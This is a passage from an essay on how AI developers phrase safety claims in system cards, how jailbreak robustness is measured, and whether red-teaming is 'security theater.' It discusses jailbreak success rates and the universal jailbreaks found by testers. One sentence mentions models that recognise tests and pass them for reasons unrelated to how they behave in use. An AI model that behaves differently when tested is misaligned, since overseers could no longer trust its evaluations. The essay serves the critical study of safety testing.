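| Document | Result | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | No "novel severe misalignment with this evaluation" | What one test found |
| Claude Opus 5, July | "no new concerning alignment properties" | Comparison with earlier models |
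| GPT-6 Astra, September | "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Comparison with an earlier model |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Catastrophic alignment risk "low rather than very low" | Overall judgement |

The GPT-5.5 wording is the most careful because it limits the claim to one test. The reliability of a comparison with an earlier model depends on how well the developers understood that model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the new model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and it rated the risk from its newer models as low instead of very low.

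OpenAI also made its wording more cautious after publication. Six days after releasing Astra's card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card reports some jailbreak results by attacker budget, and for a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it withstands all n. This is more informative than an average. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts with that success rate, Astra would withstand all ten only 41% of the time. (The figures cover the model alone, and users also face separate safeguards.)

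UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Reporting the time shows that developers have made real progress without suggesting that any system is secure. The time still depends on the testers' skill and methods, so other attackers might need far more or far less.

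### The case for and against red-teaming

Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether red-teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet or security theater". There are good grounds for calling it security theater. Developers often choose the testers, the questions, the standard for success and when to stop. A headline such as "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" sounds reassuring to readers who do not know how long it would take to find one. The public demo shows how quickly such a headline can stop being reassuring, and models that recognise tests may pass for reasons unrelated to their behaviour in use.

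These are strong objections to the claim that a model is safe, but weaker ones to red-teaming itself, which does find real problems. The UK AISI reports that its tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. A clean result can also support a limited claim about particular testers, attacks and conditions. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in such a claim instead of a score. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable each test is alongside its results.

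A limited claim can be enough to support a decision. If skilled testers need several hours and many blocked attempts to find a universal jailbreak, developers can check whether their monitoring would notice an attacker within that time. Anthropic argues that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and then update the safeguards, though it chose to do neither during the demo. Developers can test this defence by having red-teamers attack the live system without warning the staff who monitor it.
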